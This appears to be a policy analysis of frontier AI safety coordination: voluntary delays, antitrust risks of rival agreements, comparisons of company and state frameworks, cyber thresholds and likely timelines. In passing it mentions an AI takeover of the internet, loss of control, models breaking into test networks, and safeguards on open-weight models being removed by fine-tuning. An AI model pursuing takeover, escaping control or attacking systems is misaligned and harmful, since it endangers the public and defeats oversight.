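Suppose Stonebridge, Fernhill and every other signatory of a pledge delay their models by three months. None of them gets ahead of the others, but a developer that never signed can use the time to catch up. If that developer was nine months behind, it is still six months behind after the delay and few customers will have switched to it, but if it was only two months behind, it is now ahead.

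Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but they are American companies that Congress could bind by statute. Chinese developers are harder for Congress to bind, and their best models are close enough to the American ones that American developers could not slow down much without losing their lead.

Amodei's answer is to protect the American lead through export controls on the chips that Chinese developers need. According to Mowshowitz, he asks Congress to pass three bills on this subject: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He also thinks the lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are, and misjudging the gap in either direction would have serious consequences.

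His other answer is to negotiate with China, starting with a narrow ban like the one on biological weapons that he proposed at the UN. According to ABC News, the harder steps are an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would be the hardest. Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would cost little strategic advantage. The comparison is useful, but it makes the limit look easier to verify than it would be, because inspectors could count missile silos from satellites and nobody can yet count training runs that way. In November Amodei praised the White House for moving towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a much smaller measure that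 would not require either country to slow down.

Open-weight models cause a separate problem. If Stonebridge releases a closed model too early, a regulator can make it withdraw the model or add safeguards. With an open-weight model, people around the world will already have copies by the time a regulator acts, and some can remove any safeguards. Fining the developer would not recover those copies.

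Fines based on turnover may also do little to deter an open-weight start-up, since it gives its main product away. The EU caps fines for small companies at €15 million, which is small compared with the gain of 200 in Stonebridge's case, although the start-up would probably gain less too. Rules for open-weight models therefore need to take effect before release. A voluntary pledge can apply that early, but only to developers that choose to sign it.

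### Shared tests and agreed delays

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing arguments about their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

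Suppose Stonebridge and Fernhill agree to test their models on the same simulated networks and publish the results. Customers learn which model is safer, and each company still decides for itself when to release. This is relatively easy to defend, because customers with better information can push companies to compete on safety. If the two companies instead agree that neither will release a model before 1 March, customers have less to choose from until then. A court might treat that as a limit on output. Between these extremes, the risk grows as an agreement takes more decisions away from the individual company:

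| What the rivals agree | Who still decides when to release | Probable antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| To warn each other of dangerous flaws | Each company | Low, if they keep prices and plans out of it |
| To use the same tests and publish the results | Each company | Fairly low |
| To apply certain safeguards above a common threshold | Each company, once it has the safeguards | Moderate, and higher if small rivals cannot afford them |
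| To release nothing that an outside evaluator has not passed | The evaluator, in part | High without a legal basis |
| To wait a fixed time or cap the pace of progress | The group | Highest |

Developers could argue that an agreed delay makes AI safer, but they would have most trouble with this defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who say that competition forces them to cut corners would be making a very similar argument.

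Developers that agree to a common waiting period have a better argument under competition law if they can show that waiting improves the product. A bank may prefer a model that will not break into other companies' systems, and a common waiting period might be the only way for developers to offer one without losing to a faster rival. But a judge could reply that each developer is free to sell a safer model on its own, and that customers who want it will pay for it.

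Judges also have a historical reason to be wary of agreements between AI developers to delay. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. That case concerned the delay of an improvement that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying a possible danger. But the written terms of the two agreements could be very similar, and an AI developer might also have commercial reasons for wanting its rivals to wait.

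Lawfare's article focuses on a coordinated pause because a pause presents the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form". In an earlier piece from March 2026, the same writer argued that uncertainty about the law, whether justified or not, discourages developers from cooperating even on less drastic measures. That seems likely, because a company's lawyer is blamed more for approving an illegal meeting than for cancelling a useful one.

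### What protects a standards body

Congress has already given standards bodies some protection. Under a 2004 law, courts must judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work also pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of the usual triple damages. A similar law covers joint research.

The protection covers a standards body but not the companies that take part in it. It applies only to bodies that follow procedures such as openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The Standards Authority might have trouble qualifying if three developers designed it and most open-source developers were outside the first round. The protection also excludes agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

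Competitors can misuse even a proper procedure. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a competing firm, used its boiler safety code to make a small manufacturer's device look dangerous. If a Google engineer helped decide that a start-up's model was unsafe, the start-up could make much the same complaint. Independent staff and a right of appeal would therefore protect the authority as well as the start-up.

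### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day the company confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.

On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

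The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the waiver request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

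The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove an agreement. Companies may legally reach the same decision separately, even after reading each other's announcements. Altman's clearest promise in reply to Amodei was to let in outside evaluators, which does not slow anything by itself. The companies may also have meant different things by "slow". The subscribers would also need to show how much worse off they were, and they sued six days after the essay.

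Even a weak antitrust case can affect how companies behave. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Stonebridge has five million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreed delay made the service worth 10% less for six months. The damages would be $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. If Stonebridge expected a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost would be 18 in the earlier units. That raises the reward for staying out of the agreement from 230 to 248. Antitrust law adds a little to the competitive pressure that the agreement was meant to relieve.

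Altman and Amodei may both have been right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI can improve its own safeguards without anyone's permission, and it probably doesn't need permission to discuss test methods with Google. A binding limit on how fast all the companies may progress is more likely to require permission.

A US waiver would also cover only American law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that companies in Europe have no authority to ask for one. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for an exemption. A joint delay that Congress had approved could therefore still expose the same companies to EU enforcement.

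### Exemption or guidance

The idea of an antitrust exemption is older than Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that year's annual defence policy bill. According to the complaint in *Buist*, Congress has enacted no such exemption.

The administration has been hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He is also a vice chair of the White House task force that follows up on the accord, so the companies can hardly assume that the task force's approval would settle the antitrust question. The administration later dismissed the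 request as "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

The two requests are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A developer that believes all its rivals should slow down might prefer a law but want permission for a private agreement until one passes. The better objection is that if the leading developers could legally decide the pace together, they could choose one that suited them and present it as a safety measure.

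In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is less hostile to the companies but also thinks the debate exaggerates the need for a waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give developers room for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

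In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026). It asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber chose the panel and gave neither names nor vote counts, so the paper is useful for its arguments but not as a measure of expert opinion.

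One respondent thought a standards organisation could deal with the safety concerns under current law. Another warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". At least one would accept an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without one would gradually weaken competition rules. One rejected the whole approach and wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own.

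Respondents disagreed most sharply about what current law can weigh. Some thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Another replied that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. If that respondent is right, guidance can help with shared tests, which may be good for competition anyway, but can do little for an agreed delay whose only defence is that it prevents a catastrophe.

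The agencies can give guidance in two main ways. They can answer a specific request, with a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC, or they can publish general guidelines. They last issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Lawfare suggested that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

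A letter would be the quicker option if the department answered promptly, as one of the Chamber's respondents asked it to. The three companies behind the Standards Authority could describe their plan and find out whether the department objected. But a letter states only what the department intends to do. It does not bind a court, and it would not have stopped four subscribers from suing.

### How a statute or government order changes the risk

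The legal problem mostly disappears if Congress sets the waiting period. If a statute required 60 days, Stonebridge and Fernhill would each have to wait and would not need an agreement with each other. They could campaign for the statute together, since antitrust law generally does not punish companies for jointly asking the government for a rule. A statute would also cover developers that refuse to sign voluntary commitments, at least if they do business in the United States.

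Congress could also let companies agree on the details and exempt those agreements from antitrust law. It would have to specify which subjects the companies may discuss, who attends the meetings and when the permission ends. Stockbrokers' rules work partly on this principle. FINRA's members can follow common rules with less antitrust risk because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them. The companies behind the Standards Authority lost a possible legal defence when they dropped federal oversight.

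Encouragement from officials is much weaker protection. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, oil companies argued that government employees had known about and approved of what they were doing. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised their conduct. President Trump's signature on the accord is therefore unlikely to protect companies that use its regular meetings to agree on release dates. Discussing how to audit a model should be much safer.

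The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies in the interest of national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions under an approved plan. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not work. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The power might also cover shared safeguards against the theft of model weights. Using it to slow down AI would be harder to justify, since the act exists mainly to increase supplies. An administration that calls the antitrust waiver "moat-digging" is also unlikely to try.

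## How far the frameworks agree and how long agreement takes

The parties need wording they can all use before anyone can make a common rule binding, and much of it already exists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS describes the documents as agreeing on how to govern frontier models but not on what to govern, since they differ on which developers, models and harms to cover.

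### What the texts share

The company column below uses METR's December 2025 count of twelve frameworks. The other two columns draw mainly on METR's (2026) comparison of the laws, updated in July.

| Subject | Company frameworks | EU code, safety chapter | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical or biological weapons in 11, cyberattacks in 10, automated AI research in 6, manipulation in 2 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, loss of control |
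| Thresholds | In 9 | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | Developer describes its own |
| Protection of weights | In 11 | Must withstand insiders and outside attackers other than states | Developer describes its own |
| Conditions for stopping | Release in 9, development in 8 | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | None set by the law |
| Outside checks | Vary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of them; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
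| Incident reports | Not among METR's common elements | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 72 hours or 15 days |

Biological weapons are the easiest subject for a common framework, since nearly everyone already covers them. Automated AI research is harder. Half of the companies covered it, but neither the EU code nor the state laws list it as a separate danger.

Laws have already brought some company documents closer together. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's law and the EU code. That document has risk tiers for the four dangers the EU code lists, including harmful manipulation.

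The agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are good than it seems, because many of the same people worked on several of the texts. CSIS cites Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was a vice-chair for the EU code and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. The overlap should still make the texts easier to combine, since the people who wrote them already share a vocabulary.

The laws also cover very different numbers of models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, according to CSIS. Developers often keep their operation counts private, so the true numbers of models are probably higher.

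### Where the thresholds lie

Companies disagree about what a threshold should measure as well as how high it should be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wordings for cyberattacks. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold, and version 3.0 of its policy dropped the category.

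If Larkfield's model breaks into six simulated networks, OpenAI's wording requires judging how well defended the networks were. Google DeepMind's wording also requires estimating what attackers would do with the model.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating both into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year, *N*, by the chance that an attempt succeeds, *P*, and the harm from each success, *h*. The harm that the model adds is the difference between the totals with it (1) and without it (0):

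added harm = *N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀

Suppose criminals attack water companies 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $5 million of damage each time they succeed. The damage totals $100 million a year. With Larkfield's model, they make 1,200 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, which raises the total to $180 million. The model therefore adds $80 million a year, which is below a common threshold of, say, $100 million. Larkfield could not change this result by raising its own limit from five networks to eight.

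But the answer depends heavily on the estimates. If attackers succeeded 4% of the time instead of 3%, the added harm would be $140 million, well above the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures as illustrative. A developer that wanted to release a model would have a reason to choose low estimates, so outsiders would need to supply or check them.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. The companies also differ on whom the model would be helping. OpenAI's High threshold refers to novices, while Google DeepMind's refers to "low to medium resourced actors". For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring whether AI progress has sped up beyond its earlier trend, which they think covers all three companies' wording. Anthropic's difficulties with a similar threshold suggest that companies would still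 argue about the measurement.

In July, Anterola and colleagues thought a common cyber threshold could work at about the level of OpenAI's High, but not at Critical, for which the other two companies had no equivalent. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. A common High threshold could still apply to models from developers that are further behind, but OpenAI could not use it to decide when to stop.

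Agreed wording might not last long either. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its September announcement the following April to add a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely.

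The 75% figure somewhat overstates the decline, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker even if it also became stronger in some ways. A language model also did the first round of coding, although he reviewed about a third of the entries individually. He recommends that companies list every change as well as explain why they revised the document, which is sensible and would take little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its policy. A common framework could require this from all developers.

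### What triggers a halt

Suppose Larkfield's model has crossed a threshold that requires new safeguards, and those safeguards won't be ready for another three months. The table shows what Larkfield would have to stop under different wordings from the company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| Wording | What Larkfield must stop |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: pause development and deployment until safeguards can meet the risk | Training and release |
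| Amazon: do not deploy without appropriate safeguards | Release |
| OpenAI, at Critical: halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, and sufficiently minimise the risks of development itself | Development until it has a plan and enough safeguards for the development work; release until the safeguards for that are good enough too |
| Meta, at critical risk: stop development if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the risk cannot be reduced | Possibly nothing, if another model already enables it |
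| EU code: proceed with development, sale or use only if the risk is acceptable | Whatever fails Larkfield's own test of acceptable risk |
| SB 53: describe how reviews of the safeguards affect decisions | Only what Larkfield's own framework requires |

One company might therefore stop only the release, while another might also stop training. An auditor could not resolve this difference, because each company would be following its own framework. A common rule would need to specify which activity must stop and what evidence would allow it to restart.

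Numbers make a rule easier to check but can make it too narrow. xAI's framework allowed deployment if a model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the questions could repeat that test, but a model could pass it and still give a patient attacker the answer they need.

Clauses about competitors' releases make it harder to agree on a common trigger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. If each company's trigger depends on what the others have released, a test result that requires a halt in March can allow a release in June because a competitor has released a similar model in between.

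### Internal use and open weights

California's law requires a developer to explain how it reviews safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". OpenAI's framework covers agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework ties the first full risk assessment to external deployment. The EU code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life and the full assessment before the model goes on the market.

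These approaches could lead to very different results at a company that uses a new model for six months before selling it. The meaning of "extensively" is also open to argument. A common rule could instead use criteria that auditors can look up, such as how many employees have access to the model or how long it can work without a human checking it.

The disagreement over open-weight models is about whether openness counts as a danger or a benefit. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company accept weaker protection of the weights if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and can be higher for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. A factor of 3 for open weights would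 raise Larkfield's $80 million to $240 million, while a factor of 0.2 for access limited to vetted customers would reduce it to $16 million.

A developer could reasonably object that this calculation leaves out benefits such as letting outsiders study the model. But the two sides could agree on a test without settling that argument. OpenAI's framework already suggests fine-tuning (further training) the model during tests if the company plans to release the weights, and the EU code mentions that safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks. A common framework could require every open-weight developer to test how easily outsiders can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

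### Who may overrule a developer

Under the company frameworks, each company makes the final decision about its own models. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, but the American states have moved away from such powers. According to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that let the attorney general block a model, but the amended act follows California in using fines instead.

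California's penalties had also shrunk. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the maximum would have been $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, found that compulsory shutdown provisions had lost support. The summer's breaches seem to have revived interest in government intervention, since all three federal proposals of early December would let officials block a dangerous model. Whether officials should have that power may be the hardest disagreement to settle by better drafting, because it has no middle position like the one two engineers could find between five networks and eight.

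### How long each text took

| Process | Start and end | Time | Who had to agree | Precision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signature, 29 September 2026, to last deadline, 31 January 2027 | 124 days | Six companies and the White House | Dates, but no safety thresholds | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | First meeting, 17 September, to publication, 4 December 2026 | 78 days | Companies and other invited participants | Broad values | None |
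| EU code | Invitation, 30 July 2024, to publication, 10 July 2025 | 345 days | Thirteen expert authors, with comments from about 1,000 participants | Reporting deadlines and measurable risk tiers | Up to 3% of turnover, under the AI Act |
| California | Veto of SB 1047, 29 September 2024, to signature of SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 365 days | Legislature and governor | Exact thresholds for coverage, but not for danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
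| Formal international standard | Approval of the project to publication | Usually 18 to 36 months | National standards bodies | Often detailed | None, unless a law or contract adds one |

The last row gives the usual project lengths at the International Organization for Standardization. Setting a deadline does not always speed up agreement. In 2023 the European Commission gave European standards bodies until April 2025 to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but they missed the deadline.

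The rows measure different things. The accord's 124 days begin after the companies agreed on a text, and the last deadline has not yet passed. Turning Zuckerberg's idea into that text took only about a week. California's row starts with the veto of SB 1047, but legislators had been working on that bill since February 2024. The state took almost twenty months from that date.

The accord took much less time to write than SB 53, but putting it into practice is not much faster. Its first deadlines, which Stan lists, fall 93 days after the signing, while SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it. The accord also still lacks some basic definitions. After the December meeting, ITHome, a Chinese technology site summarising Semafor's reporting, noted that the "critical areas" the companies' controls must monitor had no complete definition.

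Four AI agreements are far too few to show that involving more people makes an agreement slower but more precise and easier to enforce. The two slowest also involved legislatures, which could explain both the delay and the penalties. The table leaves out efforts that have produced no rule, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, pending since September 2025.

New York shows that a state can settle on a precise text with penalties quickly. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*) and signed the amended version 98 days later. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the alignment with California "remarkably rapid". New York could move quickly because California had already written most of the text.

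### Within three months: forms and test descriptions

By early March 2027, developers and officials could probably agree on a common incident form. California asks for four basic facts about an incident. The EU code requires much more, including the root cause and the chain of events. According to METR, signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

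A common form could put California's four questions on the first page and the EU's questions on later pages. After its break-in at the water company, Larkfield could send the first page wherever a report was due and the later pages as it learned more. The White House task force could use the same form for its early-warning system, since its 120-day window ends on 12 February. Officials would mainly need to accept one another's form, which would take little effort. But a common form would not change which incidents companies must report, so California still might not hear about another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

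A common format for describing tests is also realistic. Larkfield would state how many networks it used, how well they were defended, which tools the model had, how many attempts it was allowed, and whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. Larkfield would not have to publish the test itself.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models (2026)* cites an earlier finding that no model report met a standard set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. Still, a company can describe a test it has already run without giving up a release or a customer. METR has also published example drafts of whole frameworks, which it presents as illustrations rather than recommendations.

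### Within six months: a few shared thresholds

By June 2027, the leading developers could plausibly agree on one or two thresholds, most likely for cyberattacks at about OpenAI's High level. They would need a shared set of tests, someone outside the companies to run them, and approval from antitrust counsel to meet. The planned Standards Authority could run the tests if it starts on time, or CAISI could.

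They would also have to agree on what to do when a model crosses the threshold. Otherwise Larkfield and Fernhill could both report that their models had reached "High", but one could stop training while the other carried on. A shared minimum set of safeguards would be a reasonable start, and either company could still do more.

A shared threshold for biological weapons seems unlikely by then, given how little evidence Anterola and colleagues found. A shared threshold at OpenAI's Critical level also seems unlikely. Developers would have to agree on a test hard enough for their best models, and the company whose model was about to fail would have the strongest reason to dispute the test.

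### Within twelve months: signed limits, but few in force

The United States could pass a new law with binding limits by December 2027, but it probably would not apply by then. If Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act and Trump signed it, most of its duties would not start for another 18 months.

California may be quicker, because its legislature normally finishes the year's work in September and a governor could sign AB 1 or SB 27 in the autumn of 2027. Most such laws take effect the following January. The EU already has binding duties, and a first fine within the year would clarify them more than another voluntary text would.

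An international speed limit is the least likely outcome. The G20 summit in November 2027 gives governments a date to aim for, but a limit that includes China would require a way to verify compliance. A shared definition of an incident or a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be more realistic.

The closest things to published forecasts are organisers' targets and politicians' guesses. The companies behind the Standards Authority hope to launch it by early 2027, and Senator Kennedy doubted that Congress could pass an AI bill before January. The organisers have an interest in sounding confident, and the EU code was ten weeks late even with a legal deadline, so the launch may come later than planned.

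### The case for and against moving fast

The best reason to hurry is that models are improving faster than the rules. In September 2026, Amodei feared a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. Even if it came a year later than he feared, many of the duties in the SAFE AI Act could take effect too late. Developers can also copy existing frameworks, so they do not need another year to establish that a framework should contain thresholds.

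Copying quickly is risky. When New York's legislators adopted California's definition of an incident, they gave up a better one. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research would also have been a poor choice to write into law, because the company soon had to clarify it. A quick process favours companies that already have lawyers and engineers working on the subject.

These objections apply much less to a reporting form, which officials can correct next month if a question proves useless. They are strongest for permanent limits and for any federal law that removes the states' power to do better. For a threshold, developers could adopt an imperfect number now and set a date to review it, as long as the old number stays in force until they agree on a new one. Larkfield could then argue for eight networks at the review, but it would have to keep to five until the others agreed.
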